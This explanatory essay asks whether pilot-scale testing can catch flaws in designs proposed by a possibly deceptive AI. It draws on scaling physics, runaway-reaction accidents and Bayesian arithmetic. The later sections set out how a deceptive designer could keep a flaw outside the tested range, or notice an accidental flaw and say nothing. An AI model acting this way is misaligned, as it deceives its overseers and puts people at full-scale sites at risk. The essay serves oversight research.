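# Can a deceptive AI designer defeat pilot-scale testing?

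## What is a pilot test, and whom does it trust?

A pilot test is a trial of a design at a much smaller size, number or duration than its intended use. Engineers run pilot tests before they build a new chemical plant, aircraft or weapon because they can rarely predict from calculation alone how a new design will behave, and because a small failure does less damage than a large one. If the test goes well, they enlarge the design, usually in several steps with a test at each. This process, called scale-up, ends at full scale, which is the size, number, duration and setting in which people will use the design.

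AI systems have recently begun to propose physical designs, and pilot testing is an obvious way to check them. But human engineers developed the method, and although they made mistakes, they were mostly trying to make their designs work. An AI system might propose a design that passes every small test and fails, or behaves differently, only at full scale. Whether that is a serious possibility depends partly on what engineers assume when they rely on small tests.

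A baker who has a good recipe for two loaves and must feed a thousand people faces an ordinary version of the problem. The baker can divide the desired yield by the recipe's yield and multiply every ingredient by the result. But *Scaling baking recipes up and down*, from the Culinary Institute of America's CIA Foodies, adds that a new batch size may need different equipment, mixing times and baking times, and often a test run. Toast, posting in the bakers' forum thread *Mass Effect*, reports from Hamelman's book *Bread* that large batches ferment faster than small ones, while small batches develop gluten faster because each turn of the mixer works a bigger share of the dough. A sensible baker therefore tries twenty loaves, then two hundred, before baking for the full thousand people.

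### The ladder from bench to plant

The chemical industry has a fairly settled version of the same caution, with four rungs.

Researchers use the laboratory bench to find out whether a process works at all. Typical bench output is 0.001 to 0.1 kilograms an hour, according to Universiti Malaysia Pahang's course notes on scale-up. At the upper end of that range, some firms run a mini-plant, often made of glass, which costs a fraction of what a pilot plant does and quickly reveals problems such as foaming, according to O'Reilly's *Development Stage*, a chapter of the textbook *Industrial Process Scale-up*. At this stage, the firm must decide whether to spend money on defining a real plant. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND study of 44 mostly first-of-a-kind plants, describes this decision as the hardest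 hurdle a new process faces.

A pilot plant makes 10 to 100 kilograms an hour and connects the main units that the commercial plant will need. Its main purpose is to give engineers the information they need to work out the scaling factors, which are the rules for how each quantity changes with size. They cannot design the commercial plant without them. Pilots are expensive, and Merrow and colleagues found that firms asked for the money only when they could not get the design information another way. Some firms disliked large jumps in scale, while others were happy to go straight from the bench to a commercial plant.

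A demonstration unit, at 100 to 1,000 kilograms an hour, is a small commercial plant. It runs through the whole operating range in real weather rather than in a laboratory's controlled surroundings. Digital Refining's *From bench scale to commercial unit* adds that firms use it to try out prototype equipment and find suppliers. Firms then decide whether to commit the rest of the capital. The last stage, the full-scale plant, is also a test. Operators start it on air and water, then bring it to working temperature and pressure, then feed in the real materials. In the RAND sample, this start-up took seven months on average, and it was usually when engineers found the design faults they had missed earlier.

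Government agencies use a more general series of readiness levels, which NASA pioneered in the 1980s. The US Department of Energy's *Technical Readiness Assessment Methodology* has nine. Level five is laboratory-scale testing of a nearly complete system, level six is a pilot-scale prototype, level seven is a full-scale prototype, and level nine is a plant that has operated over its full range of expected conditions.

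The case for scaling up in stages is mostly about money. O'Reilly's *Demonstration Stage*, from the same textbook, gives the rule of thumb that a demonstration plant has 1% of the full plant's capacity and 10% of its capital cost, so a failure there loses at most a tenth of the investment. Suppose the full plant costs C, the design is bad with probability p, and a bad design makes the plant a total loss. If the demonstration plant would reveal a bad design with probability d, building it first costs 0.1C and saves pdC on average, so it pays for itself when pd is greater than 0.1. A firm that puts p at 30% and d at 90% spends 10% of C to save an average of 27%. If d is only 20%, the saving drops to 6%, and the firm would have done better financially to skip the demonstration. The argument for small tests therefore depends on how likely they are to reveal a flaw.

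Even when engineers are honest, d is well below one. Merrow and colleagues found that more than half of the plants they studied missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. The causes often looked obvious afterwards ("Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete"). Skipping steps seems to make things worse. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, compares four products in its *TRA Guide*, a manual on technology readiness assessments. The Comanche helicopter began development with its main technologies at readiness levels three to five, and its cost grew by 101%. A Hughes satellite whose new solar array was already at level six had no cost growth. Four products are weak evidence, and GAO notes that the Comanche had other problems, but the difference is in the expected direction.

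T2 Laboratories, a small maker of a petrol additive in Jacksonville, Florida, skipped nearly every step of scale-up. ioMosaic's *Lessons In Chemical Process Safety* (2023) reports that the firm designed its process around a 1-litre reactor and went directly to one of 2,500 gallons, about 9,500 times the volume. It ran 41 batches and then raised the load by a third. On 19 December 2007 the cooling failed, the reaction produced heat faster than it could lose it, and the reactor exploded. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *T2 Laboratories, Reactive Hazard Recognition* reports four dead and 32 injured. Federal investigators later tested the chemistry and found that the mixture decomposed violently at just under 200°C. ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading* explains that a common rule is to stay 100 degrees below such a point,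 and that T2 had routinely run at up to about 190°C. The plant's tested range (the conditions under which anyone had tried the design) was too narrow, because 41 batches with cooling were weak evidence about a batch without it.

### Why small trials appeal for AI designs

AI designers still perform unevenly. In *PhysDesignBench*, Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 26 engineering tasks, mostly optical devices and circuits, along with simulation software and a limited number of trial evaluations. The best pass rate was 19.2%, or five tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced physically valid designs for all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two met their performance targets. Other AI designs have come closer to being used. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) describes an AI system's design for the foundation of a 20-megawatt floating wind turbine. The China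 Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, gave the design approval in principle.

Both projects could rely on physics software that engineers already trust. For a first-of-a-kind design there may be no such software, and then judging the design may be as hard as making it, though people dispute how often this is true. In his AI safety essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose adviser warns him that a strange powder will explode. The lord could check the claim by learning a great deal of chemistry or by mixing the powder himself according to a procedure he does not understand, but neither option is attractive.

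An overseer who cannot follow the reasoning behind a design can still test it on a small scale by building one piece, loading it until it breaks, and then building a larger piece. Wentworth regards this loop of trying, seeing what goes wrong and trying again as the normal method of most technical fields, and one that people are good at. But the method depends on the test revealing what goes wrong. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A test would have had to run for decades, at large scale, to show the harm.

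### Where honesty comes in

The tests of leaded petrol and T2 missed something. Engineers allow for that with safety margins and more tests, but they do not usually allow for a designer who knows the tests and has arranged for them to miss the design's flaws. The honest-designer assumption is that nobody chose a design's flaws with the tests in mind. It still allows for a designer who is careless, ignorant or far too hopeful. Similarly, a baker accepts that a cookbook's recipe may be bad, but does not suspect its author of writing it to succeed at two loaves and fail at a thousand.

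The assumption starts with the choice of test. GAO explains that in US government programmes, the programme manager or the technology's developer drafts the first assessment plan, including a list of technologies that might count as critical. An independent team then reviews the plan and confirms the list. Only critical technologies get readiness ratings, so a part that nobody lists isn't rated.

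Trust enters again when someone builds the test article, the object that undergoes the trial. A pilot plant is never just a smaller copy of the commercial plant. AIChE's *Understand Pilot-Plant Design Specifications* warns engineers against giving a pilot the specifications of a commercial plant, because the two serve different purposes. That is good advice, but it also leaves the designer free to make the pilot differ from the product. Researchers who work with AI designers have begun to close this gap in software. Momeni and colleagues rebuild each final design from the submitted files and grade it in a separate environment that the agents can't inspect or alter. The system in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) locks the description of the object under test, so that a model can't get a different object certified in its place.

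Then someone reports the results. The plant owners who spoke to Merrow and colleagues were widely sceptical of cost estimates from a process's developers, who were trying to sell it, and usually reworked the figures before relying on them. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows more clearly how much depends on the judge. In their system, a language model proposes structural designs for buildings, and a physics program accepts or rejects them. When the researchers replaced the program with a second language model, which saw the design and the code limits but no simulation results, 58% of the designs it accepted broke the building code. With a stronger model as the judge, the figure was 57%. These failures occurred without any deceit, because the judges had no access to the physics.

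The assumption is hardest to do without when deciding which differences between the pilot and the full-scale plant matter. At levels five to seven, the Department of Energy requires an analysis of how the test differed from the eventual operating conditions and what the results mean for the real plant. Instruments can't produce that analysis, and the person best placed to write it is generally whoever understands the design best. If an AI system produced a novel design, perhaps only that system understands it well enough.

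GAO wants an independent team to verify the test article, the test environment and the results, rather than have agencies take developers at their word. But the bias it focuses on is optimism, especially among contractors who hope to win a contract, and it acknowledges that an assessment is only as good as the documents and test data behind it. Data that a designer has arranged to hide a particular flaw may look normal, without the slightly inflated results that optimism tends to produce.

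### Three sources of the same failure

A scale-dependent failure is one that appears only under conditions that are present at full scale but not in the pilot. Such a failure can have three different origins.

In an honest mistake, the designer does not know of the flaw and would have fixed it if the pilot had revealed it. T2 is an example, because federal investigators concluded that the firm had not recognised all the hazards of its own process, according to Claims Journal (2009).

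A test-optimised design is one that a person or a search program selected because it scores well on the test, with no intent to deceive. This selection keeps any design that passes, including those with weaknesses the test does not measure.

A deceptive designer knows of a flaw, or plants one, and keeps it outside the tested range so that the tests miss it.

Test-optimised designs are easy to find in current AI work. In one configuration, the system of Jiang and colleagues produced designs that satisfied the physics program 91% of the time, but only 36% also passed a check on whether builders could construct them and earthquake and wind simulations that the system had never optimised against. Much of the loss occurred because the search thickened columns first, which left beams too short for their depth and broke a rule that the physics program did not check. When the researchers enforced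 that rule during the search, the share of designs that satisfied the physics program fell to 62%, but the share that passed every test rose to 45%. These results come from simulations, and the extra simulations used the same underlying physical model as the first, so the true gap may be larger.

That repair worked because the extra checks were independent of the search that produced the designs. Honest mistakes are also independent of the checks. Whether one falls inside the tested range is a matter of luck, so widening the range will tend to catch it. But a deceptive designer may know about the extra checks, or guess at them, and choose a flaw they would miss. If the designer may be deceptive, which parts of the ladder still give evidence?

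## Why can a design work small and fail large?

A small test can miss a flaw only if something that matters changes between the pilot and full scale, as it does in most designs. Engineers have studied these changes for well over a century because they can cause unexpected failures even when the designer is honest.

### A model ship is not just a small ship

Shipbuilders usually tow a small model of a hull through a tank of water to find out how much power the ship will need. The model predicts the ship's behaviour only if the forces on it are in the same proportions as the forces on the ship. Engineers express these proportions as dimensionless numbers, which are ratios of physical effects in which the units cancel. If every dimensionless number that governs the behaviour is the same for the model and the ship, engineers call the two similar and can convert measurements on one into predictions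 about the other by multiplication.

Two numbers matter most for a hull. The Froude number, V/√(gL), governs the waves that the hull makes, and the Reynolds number, VL/ν, governs the friction along it. Here V is the hull's speed, L is its length, g is the strength of gravity, and ν is the water's viscosity divided by its density.

Suppose the ship is 200 metres long and will travel at 10 metres a second, or about 19 knots. A model at 1:25 is 8 metres long. To keep the Froude number the same, the speed must fall by the square root of 25, so the tank's operators tow the model at one fifth of the ship's speed, or 2 metres a second. The waves then have the right shape, but the Reynolds number, which depends on speed multiplied by length, is 5 × 25 = 125 times too low. If the operators matched the Reynolds number instead, they would have to tow the model at 250 metres a second, roughly the speed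 of an airliner, and the waves would be badly wrong. Matching both numbers would take a liquid with 1/125 of water's viscosity, and no practical liquid has a viscosity that low.

Naval architects deal with this by calculation. They tow the model at the speed that gives the right waves, measure the total drag, and subtract the model's friction, which they calculate with a formula. They then scale up the remainder and add the ship's friction, calculated with the same formula. William Froude developed this method in the 1870s, and it works well, partly because shipbuilders have had many chances to compare its predictions with real ships.

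The prediction therefore depends on the formula as well as on the tank. In most pilot tests, the pilot supplies some of the numbers, and a theory about what changes with size supplies the rest. For a new kind of design, it's possible that nobody has ever checked the theory at full scale.

### Surface and volume

The change that matters is often geometric. If the sides of a cube double in length, its surface area quadruples and its volume grows eightfold, so each litre inside has half as much surface as before. This causes trouble for any design that produces something throughout its volume and gets rid of it through its surface.

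Heat removal is the usual example. The volume of the mixture grows with the cube of the vessel's radius, but the area of the wetted wall that carries heat away grows only with the square. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a bulletin on lessons from chemical accidents, includes this rule in its checklist for plants that handle reactive chemicals.

Temperature makes the problem worse. A vessel loses heat roughly in proportion to how much hotter it is than its surroundings, but the reaction inside produces heat at a rate that rises exponentially with temperature. In a small vessel, the two rates usually balance after a little warming, and the temperature settles. In a large enough vessel, the reaction produces heat faster than the vessel can lose it at every temperature. The heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat, until the ingredients run out or the vessel bursts.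 This process is called thermal runaway.

### The size at which a pile ignites itself

For a solid that heats itself, such as a pile of stored crops, it is possible to calculate the size at which runaway begins. The Soviet physicist David Frank-Kamenetskii solved the problem in the 1930s. The dimensionless number named after him appears, in slightly different notation, in Luthfi, Ohkoshi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation into the combustion kinetics and spontaneous ignition of sweet sorghum*:

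δ = [QρA e^(−E/RT)] × r² ÷ [λ × (RT²/E)]

The first bracket is the heat that a cubic metre of the material releases each second at the temperature of its surroundings. Q is the heat released per kilogram, ρ is the density, and A is a rate constant. E is the activation energy, which determines how steeply the reaction rate rises with temperature. R is the gas constant, and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin.

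The other terms describe how easily the heat gets out. The pile has radius r and thermal conductivity λ. RT²/E is the warming that makes the reaction about 2.7 times faster. For the sorghum that Luthfi and colleagues measured, this is about 6 degrees at room temperature.

All of these quantities except r describe the material or its surroundings, so for a given material in a given place, δ grows with the square of the radius. The radius is squared because a larger pile has less surface per litre and heat from the middle has further to travel.

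A pile settles at a steady temperature if δ is below a critical value, which depends on the pile's shape, and undergoes thermal runaway if δ is above it. *Numerical Convergence Analysis of the Frank–Kamenetskii Equation* (Woolway, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) gives critical values of 0.878 for a wide slab (with r as half the thickness), 2 for a long cylinder and about 3.32 for a sphere. *The Thermal Explosion Revisited* (Barenblatt, Bell and Crutchfield) expresses the same result in terms of size, stating that the reaction can proceed without exploding in a long cylindrical vessel only if the radius is below a critical one.

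Suppose a ball of some material with a radius of 5 centimetres has a δ of 0.1. This is far below the critical value of 3.32, so the ball is safe. Because δ grows with the square of the radius, a ball of the same material with a radius of 50 centimetres has a δ of 10, about three times the critical value. δ reaches the critical value at a radius of 5 × √(3.32/0.1), or about 29 centimetres.

The table also shows how much warmer each ball's centre would be than its surface, assuming that 6 degrees of warming makes the reaction 2.7 times faster, as in the sorghum.

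| Radius | δ | Steady warming at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.1 | 0.1°C |
| 10 cm | 0.4 | 0.4°C |
| 20 cm | 1.6 | 2°C |
| 29 cm | 3.3 | about 10°C |
| 40 cm | 6.4 | no steady temperature |
| 50 cm | 10 | no steady temperature |

A 40-centimetre ball would ignite, but careful tests of 5-, 10- and 20-centimetre balls would lead an engineer who didn't know the theory to expect manageable warming. In those tests, the warming would grow between four and five times with each doubling of the radius. If that pattern continued, the 40-centimetre ball would be only 8 to 10 degrees warmer in the middle.

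The theory lets people make much longer jumps, though these carry their own risks. Luthfi and colleagues heated six-milligram samples of sweet sorghum, took E and A from the results, and calculated that a cylindrical silo 15 metres across would not ignite if its surroundings stayed below about 83°C. But their calculation covers only the heat from combustion chemistry, and they list biological and physical processes among the causes of self-heating in stored crops. They also mention a 500-ton pile of biomass that caught fire at a Thai power plant in March 2017, when the weather must have been far cooler than 83°C. That pile may have held a different crop, so the fire doesn't refute their figure, but a silo owner would be unwise to rely on the figure alone.

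### Stirred tanks and thick parts

Heat escapes differently from a stirred tank of liquid than from a solid pile. *Equation informed time reparametrization for physics informed neural networks* (2026) explains that Frank-Kamenetskii's theory covers bodies in which heat moves only by conduction, while Nikolay Semenov's earlier theory covers bodies with the same temperature throughout. A well-stirred tank is close to Semenov's case. The mixer carries heat to the wall, so the distance from the middle matters little, and the only important effect of size is that a larger tank has less surface per litre. The ratio of heat made to heat lost therefore grows with the length of the tank instead of its square. Making a tank ten times larger in every direction raises the ratio tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for a solid.

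That makes stirred tanks easier to enlarge, but the advantage depends on the mixer. The European Commission warns that mixing is almost certain to be less effective in a plant reactor than in a laboratory one, and that a failed mixer can leave hot spots where a runaway reaction starts.

The same problem occurs in solids, such as thick composite parts, which are made of fibres set in a plastic resin that gives off heat as it hardens. *Safe Curing Limits of Thick Composite Shells* (Gebart, 2026) reports that manufacturers commonly base their heating schedules on experience with thin parts, which lose heat easily, and that the same schedule can cause runaway in a thick part.

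His analysis also shows why a thin trial piece can't be made to behave like a thick part. The outcome depends on three dimensionless numbers. The Damköhler number, which compares the heat from the reaction with the heat that conduction removes, grows with the square of the thickness. The Biot number, which compares cooling at the surface with conduction inside, grows in proportion to the thickness. The Arrhenius number, which describes how sensitive the reaction is to temperature, doesn't depend on thickness. To match a part ten times thicker, the trial piece would need surface cooling ten times stronger and a resin that reacts a hundred times faster, so it would no longer test the resin used in the real part.

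Gebart gives a formula for the greatest safe thickness under given conditions. He checked it against more detailed computer simulations rather than manufactured parts, so it shares any errors in those simulations.

### T2 Laboratories

The reactor at T2 was a stirred tank, so its problem grew only in proportion to its length, but that was enough to make it explode. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, covers the process from the first laboratory batch to the last plant batch.

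A chemist and a chemical engineer owned the firm, and neither had worked with reactive chemical processes before. In 2000 and 2001 the chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor to establish the chemistry and find the best yield. The small reactor lost heat so easily that he never had to cool it and occasionally had to warm it. He reported that the temperature never went above 380°F (193°C) and that he never saw extreme heating.

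The firm bought a used 2,450-gallon reactor for full scale, with about 9,300 times the capacity of the smaller vessel. If the two vessels had the same shape, the larger one was about 21 times as wide, and each litre of mixture had about 1/21 as much surface through which to lose heat.

The difference was obvious from the first full-scale batch, in January 2004, which heated up unexpectedly. The owners responded by adding cooling to a step that had never needed it in the laboratory. The fifth batch had a runaway reaction, and the tenth also became hotter than they expected. T2 changed the recipe for each of the first ten batches and never repeated one to isolate the problem. After batch 11, it told its investors that the plant had started up successfully. Investigators found no record of further analysis before T2 enlarged the batches in July 2005.

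When the cooling failed during batch 175, the intended reaction heated the mixture past the highest temperature the chemist had tried. A second reaction, a violent decomposition, began above 390°F, only about ten degrees hotter than the hottest laboratory batch.

Enlarging the reactor seems to have made cooling essential, so the plant depended on a water system that had no counterpart in the laboratory. When that system failed, the larger volume seems to have let the mixture heat itself to temperatures it had never reached in a flask. One of T2's consultants had recommended a hazard and operability study, which is a structured review of what would happen if each part of the process went wrong. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that T2 did one, and thought a thorough study would probably have led the firm to test how the reaction behaved when it overheated.

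T2 had skipped the pilot plant. A pilot might have prevented its accident, but other firms had accidents even after an intermediate step. The Board's report describes Concept Sciences, a Pennsylvania firm that built a 10-gallon pilot plant. In 1999, during the firm's first full-sized batch, a process vessel exploded and killed five people. MFG Chemical, in Georgia, made three batches in a 30-gallon reactor before it moved to a 4,000-gallon one, which would have about a fifth as much surface area per litre. In April 2004, the reaction in its first production batch ran away and released a toxic cloud that sent 154 people to hospital.

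When MFG scaled up, it also changed the procedure that the pilot had tested. According to the European Commission, its operators added all the main ingredients at once, although in the first two test batches they had been added gradually.

### A 12% increase at Synthron

Synthron, a maker of paint additives in North Carolina, ran a larger batch than usual in the same vessel, and the reaction ran out of control. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007) describes how, in January 2006, a customer ordered 12% more of a product than a standard batch would yield. Managers decided to make the whole order in one batch. They put nearly all of the extra reactive ingredient in at the start and changed the solvent mixture because one solvent was running short. These changes raised the peak heat output to at least 2.3 times its usual level, more than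 the condenser could remove. The resulting explosion killed one worker and injured 14.

Even a 12% larger order was a risky scale-up for Synthron, because the company did not know how much heat its condenser could remove. A previous manager had set the batch sizes by trial and error, increasing them until the condenser seemed close to its limit. The standard batches had worked, but nobody knew how much margin they left.

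### What else changes at full scale

Size is only one difference between a pilot and full-scale use, which usually also involves more units, longer running times, shared equipment, different surroundings and different users.

A fault too rare to show up in a small trial can still show up many times in large-scale use. If one unit in 10,000 has a dangerous fault, a trial of 100 units has about a 1% chance of including one, while a million units in use will include about a hundred. The same is true of repeated runs of a process. Even if T2's flask had been a perfect copy of its plant, 110 batches without an accident would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 2.7% per batch. By late 2007 T2 was making three batches a week, so a 2.7% accident rate would have meant an accident roughly every three months.

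Units can also affect one another. *Self-heating ignition of large ensembles of Lithium-ion batteries during storage*, by He, Hu and colleagues, simulated groups of between one and five million battery cells. In their model, ignition began with the cell at the centre while the outside of the group stayed at the temperature of its surroundings. A single-cell test can't reproduce this, because the cell has no neighbours to keep it warm.

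Some faults take years to develop. Heavy build-up on the cooling-water side of Synthron's condenser had reduced its capacity. Gyenes and Carson report in *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* that there was no evidence anyone had inspected or cleaned it in 30 years of service. A trial of a few weeks with a new condenser would have given a better result.

Equipment in a full-scale plant often shares water, steam and power, so a fault in one place can cause an accident in another. Gyenes and Carson describe an explosion in October 2002 at First Chemical, in Mississippi. A distillation column stood idle with chemicals still inside when workers restarted the site's boilers. Steam leaked through valves and heated the column for about eight days, until it exploded. In 1996, tests for a separate batch process on the same site had shown the firm that the chemical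 should stay below 187°C. The firm never applied that result to the column, which reached about 232°C. At T2, the cooling water came from the city supply through a single control valve, and the operator had no backup immediately available.

A plant's surroundings affect both how likely it is to fail and how much harm a failure does. Of the 32 people injured at T2, 28 were members of the public who worked at neighbouring businesses. Surroundings can also change the threshold for runaway. Barenblatt and colleagues point out that the critical radius shrinks when part of a vessel's wall is insulated, and falls to zero when all of it is. A pile that is safe in the open may therefore be unsafe when workers pack it against other goods.

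Sometimes the surroundings reverse the usual effect of size. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Propensity to self-heating ignition of open-circuit pouch lithium-ion battery pile*, found that taller piles of battery cells on a hot plate needed a slightly hotter plate to ignite. They suggest that the classical theory may not apply to batteries beside a hot surface. An engineer who trusted the theory there would have erred on the side of caution, but in other exceptions the theory might underestimate the risk.

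Finally, the people who run a pilot often helped to design it, and the people who run the plant usually didn't. Synthron's manager had been there for nine months and its chemist for three weeks, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, and neither had experience making polymers. The European Commission describes a similar gap at Nippon Shokubai's plant in Himeji, Japan. Staff normally kept only a small volume of acrylic acid in a storage tank. In September 2012 they filled it for an equipment test without starting the circulation that a full tank needed. The only notice about the circulation was 15 metres from the technician's station. The acid near the top stayed hot, began to react, and burst the tank, killing a firefighter.

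### All of these were honest mistakes

Nobody appears to have planned any of these failures. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that at T2, the owner who was a chemical engineer waved employees away from the reactor shortly before the explosion, then went back to the control room and died there.

Nobody had chosen these flaws to avoid notice, so several produced warning signs, as in T2's early batches. At Morton International, a New Jersey dye manufacturer whose reactor exploded in 1998, temperature control had been a problem in eight of 32 earlier batches, and the European Commission reports that nobody had analysed them. First Chemical had had the relevant test result for six years. Investigators look for missed warnings after an accident, so these signs probably seem clearer now than they did then. Still, firms that had followed them up could have found the flaws without any new kind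 of test.

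## What does a passed pilot prove if the designer may be deceptive?

A passed test is evidence for a design only if a bad design would have been less likely to pass. Pilots usually meet this condition when the designer is honest, because accidental flaws fall inside or outside the tested range by chance. If a pilot covers 80% of the conditions of real use, and accidental flaws are spread evenly across those conditions, the pilot can catch at most 80% of the flaws. Widening the tested range to 95% cuts the share it cannot catch from 20% to 5%.

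A deceptive designer who knows the tested range can put the flaw outside it every time, whether the tests leave out 20% of the full range or 5%. Widening the tested range makes this harder because it leaves less room for the flaw, but it doesn't proportionally reduce the number of flaws that escape detection. As long as some room remains, the bad design may be as likely to pass as a sound one, in which case the overseer learns almost nothing from a pass.

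Computer security researchers have worked with this distinction for decades. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham contrast an ordinary unreliable machine, which they call Murphy's computer, with a network that an enemy controls. The enemy's network may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They were writing about cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages that computers use to prove who they are. Most protocols involve only two to five messages, yet serious errors in two published ones went unnoticed for twelve and seventeen years. Ordinary use would probably not have revealed either error, because each did harm only when someone deliberately exploited it.

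Schneier's foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* describes a reliable program as one that works despite random errors, and a secure program as one that works despite an intelligent adversary who wants it to fail at the worst possible time. Engineers developed pilot testing to deal with random errors.

### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose a fault appears at random in 1% of trials. The probability that it doesn't appear in any of 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An engineer who has seen 300 clean trials can therefore be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 1%.

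Medical researchers call this calculation the rule of three. If none of n patients suffers a particular harm, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect drug companies to apply the rule to side effects that did not appear in their trials.

Suppose the fault never shows up under test conditions. It is then certain to escape 300 trials, or even three million. After 300 clean trials, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. That limit is correct for the test conditions, where the rate is zero, but it may be far too low for full-scale use, because the rule is valid only if the trials are a random sample of the conditions it is applied to.

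Honest testers have trouble with that assumption too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that tests predict a program's reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use. They note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thoroughly and for how long a trial looked for harm before they conclude much from a report of no harm. In an honest trial, any mismatch between test and use is accidental, and testers can reduce it by studying how people will use the product, but a deceptive designer can look for whatever mismatch remains.

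### How two passes change the odds

The sampling calculation assumes a particular kind of fault, but an overseer doesn't know which kind is present. The overseer can account for this uncertainty with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. They give each possibility a starting probability, multiply it by the chance that such a design would pass the pilot, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

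The table is for an overseer who begins 90% sure that a design is sound and thinks an honest flaw is nine times as likely as deception.

| The design is | Before testing | Chance of passing a pilot | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 0.99 | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Honestly flawed | 9% | 0.10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Deceptive | 1% | 1 | 1.10% | 1.12% |

For the last column, the three products are 0.9 × 0.99² = 0.8821, 0.09 × 0.1² = 0.0009 and 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. They add up to 0.8930, and 0.01 divided by 0.8930 is 1.12%.

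The pilots were well worth running, since they reduced the chance that the design is bad from 10% to 1.2%. But deception accounted for a tenth of that risk before the pilots and more than nine tenths afterward. More passes hardly help, because the probability that the design is sound peaks at the third pass and then falls very slightly. It falls because a sound design occasionally fails through bad luck, while the deceptive one never fails a pilot. After ten passes, the probability of deception is 1.21%.

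Sometimes the slip is much larger. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modelled a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, and that in those, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If the police start 50% sure of his guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can make them 95% sure. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

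A sound design passes nearly every pilot, so an unbroken run of passes gives engineers almost no reason to suspect deception. In a police line-up, by contrast, unanimous agreement among witnesses is suspicious because honest witnesses often disagree.

All the numbers in the table are invented, and the most important is the 1% starting probability of deception. A deceptive design that always passes keeps roughly the probability it started with, so an overseer who began at 10% for deception and 81% for a sound design would still be at about 11% for deception after two passes. An overseer who never considered deception has in effect set its probability at zero, and no test result can raise it.

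The calculation also assumes that the two pilots are independent, so the second has a 90% chance of catching an honest flaw that the first missed. But two pilots of similar size may well miss the same flaw. If the second pilot misses every honest flaw that the first missed, the probability of an honest flaw stays at about 1%.

Finally, the table assumes that the deceptive designer never misjudges a test. If a deceptive design had only a 50% chance of passing each pilot, two passes would cut the probability of deception to 0.28%. At 90%, they would cut it only to 0.91%. Passing a pilot is therefore stronger evidence against deception when a deceptive designer is more likely to make a mistake.

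### What the intermediate steps add

Scaling up in steps lets engineers predict failures as well as observe them. Unintended flaws often get worse gradually, so small versions show mild symptoms, as T2's early batches did, and engineers can measure the symptoms and extend the trend. For example, three versions of a machine, built to handle 10, 100 and 1,000 kilograms an hour, might vibrate at 3%, 10% and 30% of the breaking level. The vibration roughly triples with each tenfold enlargement, so engineers should expect it to reach about the breaking level at 10,000 kilograms an hour, even though none of the three versions failed.

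Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used trends in this way to predict failures that had not yet occurred in any test. Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users send it billions after release. A pass-or-fail test records only whether any answer was dangerous. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability that each query would produce a dangerous answer, which was often tiny but not zero. They took the ten highest probabilities in a small test set, fitted a line to how such extremes grow with the number of queries, and extended it. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. For misuse, such as requests for help making dangerous chemicals, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

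Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They also acknowledge that a small test set may miss the extremes. If a later query contained a trigger absent from the test queries, the measured probabilities and the forecast based on them would describe only the model's ordinary behaviour.

The vibrating machine has the same weakness. If its flaw takes effect only above 5,000 kilograms an hour, the three smaller versions show no extra vibration, and engineers extrapolating from the flat trend would expect the plant to be safe. The steps may then do some harm, because engineers are likely to trust a design more after watching it pass three times than after watching it pass once.

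Some unintended flaws also have thresholds. A pile of crops that heats itself ignites only above a critical size, but smaller piles warm slightly, and someone who knows the theory can use that warming to work out how close the threshold is. Software often gives no such warning. Littlewood and Strigini explain that its failures come from particular combinations of events, rather than from too much of an identifiable stress. An engineer can learn a lot by loading a beam beyond its service load, but there may be no equivalent test for the program that controls a plant.

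### What a deceptive designer has to get right

A flaw that shows no symptoms through the last pilot and then takes effect would be hard to arrange. The designer would have to know the conditions of every test, including any that engineers add late, and predict how the design behaves at full scale without building it. Honest engineers build pilots because this prediction is so difficult. The flaw would also have to produce no partial symptoms on the way up and survive the changes that other people make to the design between steps. If each of these four requirements had an independent 80% chance of being met, all four would be met only 41% of the time. A designer who is caught once may also lose the overseers' trust in every other design.

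Other forms of deception are easier. A designer who wants any serious failure at full scale doesn't need to predict as precisely as an engineer who needs the plant to work. It is even easier to notice an accidental flaw that would appear only beyond the scale of the last pilot, and say nothing. The designer would have to understand the design better than the overseers do, but wouldn't need control over the design or the tests. The table's assumption that a deceptive design always passes is therefore pessimistic for planted flaws, but may be about right for flaws that the designer has found and not disclosed.

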